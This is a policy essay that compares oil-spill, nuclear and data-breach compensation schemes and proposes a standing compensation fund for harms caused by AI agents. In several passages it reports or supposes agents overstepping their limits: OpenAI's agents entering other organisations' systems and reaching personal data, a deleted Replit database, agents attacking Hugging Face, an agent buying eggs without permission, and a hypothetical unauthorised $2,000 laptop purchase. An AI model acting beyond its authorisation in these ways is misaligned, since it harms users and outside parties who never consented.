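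In November 2002 the Prestige, a 26-year-old single-hulled tanker, broke up off north-western Spain and spilled 63,000 tonnes of oil. The owner's liability was limited to about €23 million, and the IOPC Funds could add about €149 million, but the losses were well over €1 billion. The funds initially paid only 15 per cent of each accepted claim, and later 30 per cent, so that the first claimants would not take all the money. The Spanish government compensated many fishermen itself, acting as the payer of last resort.

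Private inspection did not prevent the Prestige spill. The American Bureau of Shipping, a company that certifies ships as seaworthy, had approved the ship. Spain sued the company in New York and lost. Governments agreed to create the Supplementary Fund in 2003, within months of the spill. It gives future victims a better chance of full payment but gives shipowners no stronger reason to replace old ships.

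### Why tankers spill less oil

Tankers now spill far less oil than they used to. The number of spills of more than 7 tonnes has fallen by over 90 per cent since the 1970s, even though ships carry more oil, according to *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* from ITOPF, a spill-response organisation funded by the shipping industry.

| Period | Spills of 7 tonnes or more | Average per year | Oil lost (tonnes) |
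|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 358 | 36 | 1,134,000 |
| 2000s | 181 | 18 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 63 | 6.3 | 164,000 |
| 2020–2025 | 43 | 7 | 42,000 |

The number of spills is a better measure than the amount of oil, because a single wreck can account for most of a decade's total. The Sanchi, which sank off Shanghai in 2018, accounted for about 70 per cent of the oil that tankers lost in the 2010s. The number of spills seems to have stopped falling, since ITOPF (2026) counts slightly more a year in this decade than in the last. The figures exclude spills from oil wells, such as Deepwater Horizon.

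Liability may have contributed to the fall in large spills, but the timing does not prove it. About half of all large spills since 1970 happened in the 1970s, so much of the improvement came before the American law of 1990. The first international liability treaty took effect in 1975, but its effect is hard to separate from those of other changes. Stricter rules on tanker design followed within a few years, European countries began coordinated port inspections in 1982, and navigation equipment improved throughout the period.

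Double hulls probably explain more of the later fall. Collisions and groundings caused most of the spills in ITOPF's records, and in a moderate collision a second hull can keep the oil in after the outer one breaks, even if the captain is no more careful than before. The 1990 Act required double hulls on new tankers, international rules followed in 1992, and single-hulled tankers disappeared from most of the trade over the next two decades. Because the same Act also made liability stricter, the effects of the two changes are hard to separate, even in American waters.

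Spills also fell worldwide, although a shipowner's liability limit is much easier to break under American law than under the treaties. This suggests that the details of liability mattered less than the rules on ships. But liability probably affected safety indirectly, through the oil companies. After the Exxon Valdez spill, they began sharing inspection reports on the tankers they hired, and an owner whose ship failed could lose its best customers. That threat probably improved safety more than any levy on oil, because it depended on the condition of the particular ship.

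### The layers of nuclear cover

In the 1950s American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because one accident could have bankrupted them. Private insurers offered only $60 million of cover. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and capped liability for any accident at the total of $560 million. In 1975 Congress began replacing the government's share with money from the industry. Government cover ended for large reactors in 1982, when the country licensed its 80th (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, *The Price-Anderson Act*, 2021).

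Each site now carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every owner of a large reactor must pay a retrospective premium of up to $158 million per reactor, or $165.9 million with a surcharge. With 95 reactors in the scheme, about $16.3 billion is available for each accident, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Arceneaux and colleagues found that this was more than the nuclear industries of the next ten countries could provide combined.

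After a severe release of radiation, the owners and insurers waive most of their legal defences. Victims have to prove that the release harmed them, but not that anyone was careless. The site's insurance policy also covers suppliers and contractors, so victims need not work out whether the operator or the maker of a faulty valve was to blame. A similar rule would spare our clinic the argument between the developer and the software company. The drawback is that the valve maker has less reason to make better valves.

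Suppose an accident at one reactor causes $10 billion of damage. The insurers pay $500 million, and the owners share the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of the damaged reactor pays no more than anyone else. If it could have reduced the yearly chance of this accident by one in 10,000, the public benefit would have been $1 million a year:

| Who would have saved money | Expected saving per year |
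|---|---|
| The owner, on its own retrospective premium | $10,000 |
| The site's insurers | $50,000 |
| The owners of the other 94 reactors | $940,000 |

The second layer is therefore a flat levy that plant owners pay after an accident. It does little to reward an owner for its own care, but it gives each owner a strong interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

Payment could also be slow, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million a year per reactor. The full $100 million in this example would take more than four years to arrive. If claims exceeded $16.3 billion, the industry would owe nothing more. Congress has promised to consider further help for victims, but the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

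The government still provides accident cover for some small reactors. A plant made up of several reactors of less than 100 megawatts each might need only $74 million of insurance and would owe no retrospective premiums. The government would pay for damage above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million.

### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

No American accident has used the second layer. The largest, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, partly melted a reactor in March 1979 but released little radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and asked them to return what they did not spend. Some families returned several thousand dollars in all. The insurers also reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages.

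The early payments were fast and generous by the standards of the other schemes in this section, but later claims took longer. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, decided that the accident was not severe enough to trigger the waiver of defences. The last lawsuits ended in 2003. Insurers paid about $71 million, including $29 million for legal and other expenses.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million and took 12 years. The owner's loss was therefore many times larger than its liability to the public, and the risk of such a loss may be the main financial reason that nuclear operators take care. An AI developer whose agent deletes a customer's records usually suffers no such damage.

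The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to the Congressional Research Service, and cost more than $200 billion in total, according to Arceneaux and colleagues. Earth Track, a group that studies energy subsidies, calculates that the liabilities were more than 15 times the maximum size of the American pool.

That ratio may make American cover look smaller than it is. Three reactors released radiation at Fukushima, and the Congressional Research Service counts a separate set of retrospective premiums for each, which raises the limit for a similar American accident to $47.8 billion. The industry would still cover only about half of the $90 billion. It would owe nearly $500 million per reactor, and the pool shrinks whenever a plant closes.

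Japanese law set no limit on the operator's liability, but the Tokyo Electric Power Company could not pay the compensation. The government had to provide the money, to be recovered over many years from the company and the rest of the industry. Removing a cap on liability therefore does not guarantee that victims receive more.

### Who inspects the plants?

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the $500 million policies, has its own engineers, who inspect plants and make recommendations to the owners. It sets premiums mainly by a reactor's size and location, with discounts or surcharges for the reactor's operating record.

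These prices are too low to influence safety much. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, so even waiving it entirely would save only enough to pay for a minor improvement. The insurers hold about three-quarters of the premiums in reserve for ten years and then return part of that money. They had returned $782 million by 2018, but the refunds depended on claims across the whole industry, so a plant's own record made almost no difference to its refund. Taking part in the second layer cost a flat $30,000 per reactor in 2019.

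Insurance for the plants themselves gives owners a larger stake. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began requiring owners to carry cover for stabilising and cleaning a damaged site, and the minimum is now $1.06 billion. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that the reactor owners control, provides it. NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014) for a Texas plant cost $4.785 million a year and allowed NEIL to demand ten times as much after heavy losses. According to the rating agency AM Best, NEIL has never used this power, but it requires members to have a good credit rating or put up collateral. Without that requirement, Shavell's judgment-proof problem would reappear inside the mutual, because a bankrupt member could not pay its share.

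The owners also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, observe a plant at work, compare it with the best in the industry and report to its managers. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, notes that NEIL requires its members to join INPO. A company that ignores INPO therefore risks losing insurance it needs to operate.

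INPO has sometimes used its influence forcefully. In 1987 the NRC shut Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant after finding that operators had slept on duty. INPO had warned the company's managers for years. After the shutdown, it sent its criticisms to the board of directors and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. The threat of losing their jobs probably had more influence on the two executives than a discount on a $1 million premium.

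Trout concludes that INPO has been very effective, citing Rees's 1996 history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, and a 2022 dissertation by Gudgel. Trout argues for similar insurance for AI and now works for an AI underwriting company, so this is an advocate's reading. The conclusion is also difficult to test independently, because INPO keeps its plant evaluations confidential. The favourable account of the insurers in Arceneaux and colleagues' report to Congress is not independent either, because American Nuclear Insurers supplied much of it.

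Other evidence does suggest that American plants have become safer. The NRC tracks eight categories of incident that could have led to a damaged reactor core, and by 2020 six were falling and two were steady. But the NRC has inspectors at every plant, and it tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, while the industry was setting up INPO. Both changes applied to every American reactor, so researchers cannot compare plants with and without INPO.

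The absence of another accident like Three Mile Island is also weaker evidence than it appears. Arceneaux and colleagues put the chance of core damage somewhere in the American reactor fleet at 5 per cent per decade. If the true risk were three times as high, the chance of going four decades without such an accident would still be slightly above 50 per cent.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

The economist Anthony Heyes argued in Regulation (2002) that the liability cap is plainly a subsidy. If the government paid someone's car insurance, that person would benefit every year, with or without a crash. Reactor owners likewise save the cost of insuring against damage above the cap. The industry replies that it pays for all the cover the Act requires. Heyes accepts this but points out that the subsidy comes from not having to insure against the remaining damage.

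Nobody knows how large a subsidy the Price-Anderson liability limit gives nuclear power. Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, used the price of existing insurance to estimate what cover for the largest accidents would cost. They put the subsidy before 1982 at $60 million a year for each reactor. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a reply with the same title, argued that the earlier paper had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten, which would make it $6 million to $15 million.

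Heyes later called both estimates, including his own, unreliable. The method works only if insurers know the risk of a catastrophe and charge accordingly, but they have almost no accidents to learn from. Heyes guessed that the subsidy could be from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, or roughly $40 million to $2.4 billion a year for a large reactor. Even the low end is far above the corrected estimate. The figures are too uncertain to show whether the subsidy is worth its cost.

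The cap should also weaken owners' incentive to prevent the worst accidents. Heyes accepts that an owner would still lose its plant and reputation, but thinks this loss would be much smaller than the harm a worst-case accident could do. Regulators then have to ensure that owners do not neglect safety, and Heyes doubts that regulators will.

Trout replies that a company's assets limit its liability even without a cap. A high cap with compulsory insurance can therefore give a company more reason to take care than unlimited liability it could never pay. This is a good defence of the $16.3 billion total, which is more than many single owners could raise, but it is less convincing for the individual owner. A company worth $20 billion with one reactor could pay far more than the $165.9 million it would owe after an accident, so the cap does reduce its liability.

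Insurers could probably also offer more cover for harm to the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of nuclear subsidies, notes that far more insurance is available for plant damage and lost business than the industry says is the maximum for outside victims. Operators must already carry more than $1 billion in cover for cleaning up a site, compared with $500 million for the public.

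### What the schemes depend on

Victims of oil spills and nuclear accidents can identify the operator. A reactor is licensed and stays in one place. Tankers are harder to deal with because their owners may be registered abroad, as the Prestige's was in Liberia, but a port can turn away any ship without proof of insurance. A government could require the same proof from companies that sell AI agents, although not from everyone who runs an open model at home.

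Retrospective premiums work best among a few companies that can all pay. In 2020 the United States had 94 reactors on 56 sites, and their owners mostly sold electricity in different regions, so they could share safety lessons without helping a rival. The presidential commission on Deepwater Horizon recommended a similar safety institute for offshore drilling, but recognised that oil companies compete more directly and would be warier of sharing information. The leading AI developers are few enough for a mutual insurer, but they compete at least as fiercely as oil companies.

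An inspector also has to be able to find the danger. A surveyor can measure the thickness of a tanker's steel, and an INPO team can watch a nuclear plant's control room for two weeks. Both will miss some faults, as the approval of the Prestige shows, but the ship or plant will be much the same a month later, while an AI agent may have changed substantially.

Finally, a fund has to put a price on the damage. This is fairly easy for a beach cleanup or a week in a hotel after an evacuation, but much harder for a cancer that appears decades after a small dose of radiation. Courts have also generally refused claims under the Price-Anderson Act for distress without physical injury. Many victims of AI agents would have a similar problem. The people whose personal details OpenAI's agents reached may suffer no loss for years, and if someone then steals their identity, they will struggle to prove where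 the thief got the data.

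## What have data breach settlements achieved?

Americans whose personal details have been stolen by hackers already face harm that may not show for years. They usually sue through a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of everyone in the same position. The company they sue typically pays an agreed sum into a fund without admitting fault. A judge approves the terms, and an administrator divides the money among the people who claim.

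### Equifax, from the breach to the last payment

Equifax, an American credit bureau, collects records of people's borrowing and sells them to lenders. On 7 September 2017 it announced a breach that exposed the details of about 147 million people, including Social Security numbers, the government identifiers that thieves can use to borrow in someone else's name. Many of these people had never chosen to deal with Equifax, so they were outside victims, like the imaging centre.

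More than 300 class actions ended up before one federal judge in Georgia, who approved a settlement in January 2020. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Order Granting Final Approval of Settlement* (2020), Equifax paid $380.5 million into a fund for victims, lawyers and administration. It promised up to $125 million more if proven losses required it. Victims could claim:

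- up to $20,000 for documented losses, such as the cost of fraud or of freezing a credit file
- $25 an hour for up to 20 hours spent dealing with the breach, ten of them without documents
- at least four years of credit monitoring, which warns people of suspicious activity on their credit file, or a cash payment if they already had such a service.

The cash alternative caused most of the trouble. News reports said that consumers could get $125, often without mentioning who was eligible. The settlement capped these payments at $31 million in total, enough to pay $125 to only 248,000 people, about one victim in 600. Millions applied within days. Nine days after the settlement became public, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, warned that claimants would get "nowhere near" $125 (Morris, 2019, *Equifax Data Breach Victims Drained Its $31 Million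 Settlement Fund*). The court let people who had asked for cash switch to monitoring.

The first payments for the Equifax breach went out in December 2022, more than five years after it happened. Many recipients reported getting $5.21. According to NBC4 WCMH-TV's *Equifax breach payments start going out*, this implies that about 5.95 million people claimed cash, and that each victim would have received 21 cents if all of them had applied. The administrator made the final payments, including a top-up for earlier claimants, in November and December 2024. Victims who discover misuse of their data can still get free help until January 2029, according to the FTC.

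Equifax (2024) puts the total for the cash alternative, lost time and out-of-pocket losses at about $70 million. That is 48 cents for each person affected, and less than the $77.5 million that the victims' lawyers received. The fund also paid for credit monitoring, which 3.3 million people had claimed by December 2019. The Georgia court put the monitoring's retail value at roughly $6 billion, but providing it cost far less. The fund covered the first seven million subscribers, and Equifax would have owed about $2 billion more if all 147 million victims had signed up. That is about $14 per extra subscriber for four years of monitoring that retails for about $1,200.

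Victims who received small payments were not necessarily badly undercompensated. Equifax says that Chinese military hackers stole the data and that there is still no evidence anyone has sold or used it. If nobody has, most victims lost some time and peace of mind but no money. But Equifax has an obvious interest in saying this, and nobody can tell from a stolen number alone where a thief got it.

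Hundreds of banks and credit unions that bore costs from the Equifax breach sued separately. Equifax settled by agreeing to pay $7.75 million, including $2 million in legal fees, and promising to spend $25 million on security, according to CU Times' *Judge Signs Off on Equifax's $7.75M Settlement With FIs* (2020).

### T-Mobile and AT&T

Hackers stole data on an estimated 76.6 million people from the phone company T-Mobile in 2021. The settlement created a $350 million fund and required the company to spend another $150 million on security, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's *In re: T-Mobile Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2024).

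The newest large settlement is AT&T's, which covers two breaches that became public in 2024. A judge in Dallas gave final approval on 2 October 2026, and Daily Voice's *AT&T's $177M Data Breach Settlement Approved* (2026) reports nearly 5 million claims. The breaches affected about 73 million and 109 million people, according to *$177 Million AT&T Data Breach Class Action Settlement*, but some people were affected by both.

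| | Equifax | T-Mobile | AT&T |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | 147 million | 76.6 million | 109 million to 182 million |
| Fund | $380.5 million, plus up to $125 million | $350 million | $177 million |
| Fund per person affected | $2.59 | $4.57 | $0.97 to $1.62 |
| Claims as a share of people affected | Over 10 per cent by December 2019 | About 3 per cent | About 3 to 5 per cent |
| Usual cash payment | $5.21 in the first round | $56.54 or $226.19 | $6.50 to $40 (estimate) |
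| Most a victim could claim for proven losses | $20,000 | $25,000 | $5,000 or $2,500, depending on the breach |
| Victims' lawyers | $77.5 million | $45.8 million | $59 million |
| Required security spending | $1 billion over five years | $150 million over two years | None reported |

T-Mobile's claimants received at least ten times as much as most of Equifax's, although T-Mobile's fund was slightly smaller. This was mainly because few people claimed and the settlement did not limit cash payments to a small part of the fund. If all 76.6 million eligible people had claimed, they would have received less than $5 each. The size of a typical payment is therefore a poor measure of how much a company paid, or of deterrence, because these funds cost the company about the same whether 2 million people claim or 20 million.

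Some people with proven losses got much more. Two T-Mobile customers reported receiving more than $4,000, though one had claimed only $1,800, according to Android Authority's *People are getting over $4,000 each from the T-Mobile data breach settlement* (2025).

The lawyers who sued T-Mobile originally won $78.75 million in fees, or $7,000 to $9,500 an hour. A customer appealed, and the Eighth Circuit found the award unreasonable because the case had "barely gotten off the ground" before it settled. ClaimDepot's *T-Mobile Payments Issued in $350M Data Breach Settlement* gives the final fee as $45.8 million, which left $33 million more in the fund. Payments began in May 2025, and at least one customer's cheque arrived a year later, according to PhoneArena's *T-Mobile is still surprising some customers with checks*.

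### Why awards stay low

Companies can settle cheaply because their victims might lose in court. American federal courts hear a claim only from someone with standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused. In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a risk of future harm is not enough on its own to claim damages. Someone whose Social Security number is for sale may therefore have to wait until it is used for fraud before suing. TeachPrivacy, a privacy law blog, describes many courts' attitude as "no harm, no foul". Kheyfets and Reinke (2026), in *Legal and Economic Analysis of “Risk of Future Economic Harm” Theories*, add that even victims who establish standing will struggle to win damages for a whole class based on a speculative risk.

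A victim of actual fraud still has to trace it to one breach. Someone who had an Equifax file and accounts with both phone companies may have had the same Social Security number stolen three times. If a thief then takes out a loan in that person's name, each company can blame the other two. Equifax argued that nobody could plausibly show their injuries came from its breach rather than another. The settlement used a looser test and covered losses "fairly traceable" to the breach, so some victims probably did better than they would have at trial.

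Equifax also argued that Georgia law imposed no duty on it to protect personal information. The judge allowed the negligence claims to proceed, but a later decision by the state's supreme court strengthened the company's argument. The judge warned that without a settlement "many if not all class members" might receive nothing.

Most victims' losses are also too small to justify suing individually, even when the total is large. If each Equifax victim spent one hour dealing with the breach, their losses at the settlement's rate of $25 an hour would total almost $3.7 billion, nearly ten times the fund. To recover such small individual losses, victims need a class action, and a judge must first agree that their cases are similar enough to decide together. In November 2019, a federal court in California refused to let victims of a Facebook breach seek damages as a class.

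The people whose birth dates and addresses OpenAI's agents accessed would face all these difficulties. The clinic would face fewer, because its loss is clear and an intact log could show the cause.

Small financial losses from agents could be almost as hard to recover as those from data breaches. Suppose an agent overpays a million customers' bills by $8 each. A class action would work well if one fault caused every overpayment. But customers give their agents different instructions and permissions, so the developer could argue that each customer's claim needs its own trial. Many American companies' standard terms also bar customers from joining class actions.

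### What breaches cost companies

In *Examining the Costs and Causes of Cyber Incidents* (2016), RAND policy researcher Romanosky studied more than 12,000 incidents, including data breaches, privacy violations and phishing, and found that a typical incident cost the company about 0.4 per cent of its annual revenue. The typical cost was about $200,000, roughly what a company spent on information security in a year, according to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016). By comparison, retail shrinkage (mostly theft and damaged stock) costs 1.3 per cent of revenue and online fraud 0.9 per cent, according to eWeek.

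If a company has a one in ten chance of a $200,000 incident each year, halving that chance would save it $10,000 a year on average, which would hardly pay for a serious improvement in security. Schneier on Security's *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (2016) concludes that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

Romanosky also said that being breached "doesn't change the behavior or strategy of a company". This is an inference, because the study measured what incidents cost and not what companies did afterwards. It also left out victims' costs, so the low figure could mean that most breaches do little harm or that other people bear most of the harm. Companies are spending too little on security only in the second case.

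The typical cost of a breach is also a poor guide to the cost of the largest ones. Equifax's $380.5 million settlement was about 11 per cent of its 2017 revenue, a serious loss even for a profitable company. But T-Mobile's $350 million was about 0.4 per cent of its 2022 revenue, and AT&T's $177 million is roughly half a day's revenue. Cyber insurance may also pay part of these settlements.

Companies can also reduce their legal risk after a breach instead of preventing the breach. *Empirical Analysis of Data Breach Litigation* (Romanosky, Hoffman and Acquisti, 2014) examined more than 230 federal lawsuits from 2000 to 2010. The odds of a lawsuit were 3.5 times greater when people had suffered financial harm, and six times lower when the company offered free credit monitoring. Companies that offer monitoring may also handle breaches better in other ways, so the offer may not explain the whole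 difference. If the offer does reduce lawsuits, a company can buy some legal protection for a few dollars per victim without fixing its security.

### What publicity does

Every American state now requires companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain personal data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared states that adopted these laws at different times between 2002 and 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. Some of that reduction may have come from people protecting themselves after a warning rather than from better security.

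Investors usually react mildly to breaches. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that share prices fell by about 0.6 per cent on average around the announcement, and that the effect soon faded. Equifax's shares, by contrast, fell by about 35 per cent in just over a week. The company lost roughly $6 billion in value, almost 16 times what it later paid into the fund. Its chief executive left within three weeks of the announcement. But the shares had recovered most of the loss by the time of the settlement.

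Some evidence suggests that companies change after a serious attack. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya et al., 2021) found that attacked companies cut their chief executives' bonuses and strengthened their risk management. There is less evidence on security budgets because companies seldom publish them.

Bad publicity did not prevent repeated breaches at T-Mobile. The 2021 breach was the company's fifth in four years, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *T-Mobile to Pay $500 Million to Settle Claims Related to 2021 Breach*. In January 2023, six months after agreeing to settle, T-Mobile disclosed another breach, which affected about 37 million accounts. That intrusion began only four months after the agreement, too soon to be a fair test of the $150 million security programme, but the prospect of a large payment had not prevented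 it either.

### What court-ordered security work does

The settlement required Equifax to spend $1 billion on security and related technology and to meet detailed security requirements. An independent assessor would audit its compliance, and a court could enforce the requirements. Mary Frantz, a security expert whose statement supported the settlement, thought the 2017 attack would probably have failed if these measures had been in place.

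This seems more likely to change a company's conduct than a payment to victims, because it specifies the precautions and requires someone to check them. The spending target may have mattered less. Equifax says it has spent more than $1.5 billion on security and technology, so it might have spent the required minimum of $1 billion without the order. "Related technology" is also a broad category that could include upgrades the company wanted for other reasons.

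An order of this kind binds only one company, and only after the harm has occurred. Competitors may learn from it, but they don't have to take the same precautions. Publicity can also influence competitors, although its effect is much less certain than the order's. For a company the size of AT&T, the payment to victims probably has less influence than either the order or the publicity.

The court order that California wants against OpenAI would be harder to write than Equifax's. A rule about what an agent may do during testing could be out of date when the next model is released, unlike a rule about encrypting a database, which still makes sense after a software update.

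## How would a compensation fund for AI harms work?

A standing fund for AI harm would collect money in advance, so it could also pay victims who have nobody to sue. A data breach settlement, by contrast, creates a fund only after victims have sued a company that can pay. No government appears to have set up a standing fund for AI harm, but lawyers have been designing them since the 1990s.

### From the Turing registry to guarantee schemes

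In *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences*, Karnow (1996) expected networks of software agents to cause accidents that no court could trace to one person's mistake. Karnow proposed a "Turing registry" that would examine agents submitted by developers and quote a premium for each. The premium would rise with the agent's freedom to act, and would also depend on how well it responded to remote instructions and how quickly it shut itself down after entering another network. Approved agents would carry an encrypted mark, and airlines, hotels and other businesses would admit only marked agents.

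If a marked agent scrambled an airline's database, the registry would pay once it had established that the agent was involved, without having to determine who was careless or which of many interacting programs was mainly to blame. It might limit its payments per agent or per event, and refuse sites that kept no backups. Karnow conceded that the registry might not help a neighbourhood that lost power because an agent had diverted the electricity. The design was weakest for outside victims like these residents, who had never admitted an agent to any system.

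In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for some robots, backed by a fund for damage that no policy covered. It also suggested limiting the liability of manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund. In October 2020 Parliament proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems, with payments of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage. It rejected a publicly funded European scheme to fill gaps in insurance, but left room for temporary national funds after exceptional mass damage. The Commission's 2022 proposals did not include a European fund.

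*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019) proposes AI guarantee schemes modelled on the deposit guarantee schemes that repay customers of a failed bank. The schemes would compensate victims when a lawsuit had little chance, either because nobody could have foreseen the harm or because the case would cost too much to fight. Developers would have to join, since a voluntary scheme would attract mainly the least reliable ones. They would pay in advance into separate funds for different sectors, at rates that reflected their risk. A victim who accepted an award would give up the right to sue.

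Making compensation depend on whether harm was unforeseeable is awkward, because the administrator would have to predict whether a court would have called it foreseeable, and a fund should spare victims that argument. Erdélyi and Erdélyi also thought a shock large enough to drain such a fund was highly unlikely, so they saw little need for extra charges after an accident. That was easier to believe in 2019 than now, when one company's agents have entered dozens of organisations' systems.

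### Three current proposals

A fund proposed for the European Union in 2024 would cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm from high-risk AI systems. The EU's AI Act defines that category, which includes systems for recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The companies that provide these systems would pay for the fund, and distributors would pay in place of providers outside the EU. Claimants would not have to show that the system was defective. One official could decide simple claims using a list of recognised injuries, and a panel of three would decide harder ones.

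The design leaves property damage and financial loss to the courts, partly because arguments over property would slow payment. That exclusion is sensible for cars and medical devices, but it would rule out claims for the deleted Replit database, the Hugging Face break-in and the clinic's records. Agents mostly work with files and money, so this fund would receive few claims from their victims.

*Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI* (Tran, 2025) proposes a compensation fund for regulatory sandboxes, in which a government relaxes some legal rules so that selected companies can test products under supervision. Those exemptions can remove a victim's usual grounds for suing. Tran argues that a government that designs and supervises the tests helps to create the risk, so it should compensate victims whether or not the company was careless. Public money would also help small firms in poorer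 countries that could not afford to pay victims.

Shared responsibility is a good argument for sharing the cost, but not for moving all of it to taxpayers. If the state paid for every accident, the company would have little reason to be careful apart from its supervisor's oversight. Making the company pay the first part of each loss would help. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, a later paper by the same author, notes that few scholars favour full state funding unless the government is deeply involved in the activity or benefits from it. A sandbox fund would also not have compensated Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running its own private test.

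The "net" that Haykel describes would start with a published schedule of covered harms. A pilot might cover only unauthorised payments that agents make above a minimum amount. Haykel considers the lack of data a critical obstacle, because an administrator cannot work out what to charge developers without knowing how often agents fail. A federal programme for reporting incidents would help to provide that data.

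A published schedule would also change who decides whether victims receive anything. *What Comes After Harm?* found that this usually depends on companies' discretion or legal negotiation, with little involvement from the victims.

| | European fund | Tran | Haykel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from a high-risk AI system | Harm from a test in a regulatory sandbox | A harm on a published schedule |
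| Eligible victims | Injured people and some relatives of the dead | People harmed by the tests | Open; the examples include consumers and businesses |
| Proof | That the system caused the injury; no defect needed | No fault or defect needed; test of cause not specified | That the harm occurred and is on the schedule |
| Source of money | Providers or distributors | The state | Contributions from developers |
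| Caps | None; aims at full compensation | Not specified | Amounts left to the schedule |
| Can victims still sue? | Yes for property and financial loss; unclear for injuries | Left open | Possibly, for example after severe harm |

Haykel's pilot seems the most practical place to start. Payment records show exactly what an agent spent, and the losses are small enough that a new fund's mistakes would not bankrupt it.

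### What to charge the levy on

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists possible taxes on chips, AI companies' revenue, data centres' electricity and tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The money from such taxes need not go to victims. One American bill would tax tokens to pay for housing, infrastructure and care for children and older people, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Any of these taxes could finance a compensation fund, but some would track the amount of harm much more closely than others.

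Suppose a fund must raise $60 million a year to cover claims, and it collects from two developers whose agents perform the same number of tasks. The careful developer has revenue of $600 million, and its agents cause $10 million of the claims. Its cheaper rival has revenue of $300 million, and its agents cause $40 million. The other $10 million comes from untraceable copies of open-weight models.

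| Levy charged on | Careful developer pays | Rival pays |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $40 million | $20 million |
| Number of tasks | $30 million | $30 million |
| Past claims | $12 million | $48 million |

A levy on revenue is easy to check against a company's accounts. But here the careful developer pays four times the cost of the harm it causes, while its rival pays for only half of the harm it causes. If customers will pay more for a safer agent, the higher price raises the careful developer's levy further.

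A levy on tokens would tax precautions. An agent that rereads its instructions, checks its work and has a second model review a deletion uses more tokens than one that skips these steps.

Counting agents would be worse, because one program can start hundreds of copies and stop them within minutes. Published counts of the agents that attacked Hugging Face still differ by hundreds. The computing power used to train a model is easier to measure, but it indicates what the model might be able to do, not what its users allow it to do.

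People who run open-weight models, which may earn their developers nothing, would at least pay a charge on chips or electricity. But weather forecasters who use the same chips would pay it too, and the charge would be the same for a safe agent as for a dangerous one.

Charges based on past claims most closely match the harm each developer causes, but they give developers a reason to hide incidents, and a new company has no claims history. An AI fund could charge new companies close to the industry average, as workers' compensation insurers do with small employers, and adjust the charge for precautions it can observe. *Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that insurers could set premiums using logs of how agents and users interact, with discounts for recognised safeguards. A fund could use the same information if developers let it see the logs.

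### Who counts as a victim?

Outside victims such as the imaging centre have the best claim to a fund's money, because they had no say in the agent's use. Paying deployers for their own losses would give them less reason to supervise their agents.

The fund must then decide how remote a loss it will cover. Karnow's examples range from corrupted data, through an aircraft collision and a power cut, to a fall in the share price of an aircraft parts maker. A fund that paid only for damaged data would not compensate the imaging centre for its cancelled scans, but if it paid for all lost income, every shop in a country could claim when an agent disabled a payment company. Capping each claimant's award for lost income would be a reasonable compromise, since the American oil spill law shows that a statute can cover lost profits without requiring physical damage.

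Compensation is also harder to arrange when harm crosses borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. A national fund in the United States might well refuse to compensate patients harmed by the chatbot, even if the developer's levy depended on its worldwide sales. The patients' own country could create a fund, but it would struggle to collect anything from the developer.

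### An unauthorised $2,000 purchase

Suppose a photographer asks an agent to compare laptop prices, and it buys one for $2,000. The shop refuses to take it back, so she asks her bank to reverse the charge. American law limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, but the bank may reply that she authorised the purchase by giving the agent access to her account. Haykel recounts that a Washington Post reporter gave OpenAI's Operator agent similar access in 2025, and it spent $31.43 on eggs without permission.

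The photographer applies to the fund with her bank statement, her instruction and the bank's refusal. The administrator asks the developer for the agent's log and checks whether she approved the purchase. If the developer cannot produce the log, the fund should presume she did not, because otherwise the developer would benefit from losing it.

The fund takes the laptop and pays her $1,900, leaving her to bear $100 to discourage claims for trivial losses. It adds the payment to the developer's record. If the deployer had switched off a confirmation step, the fund could bill the deployer instead.

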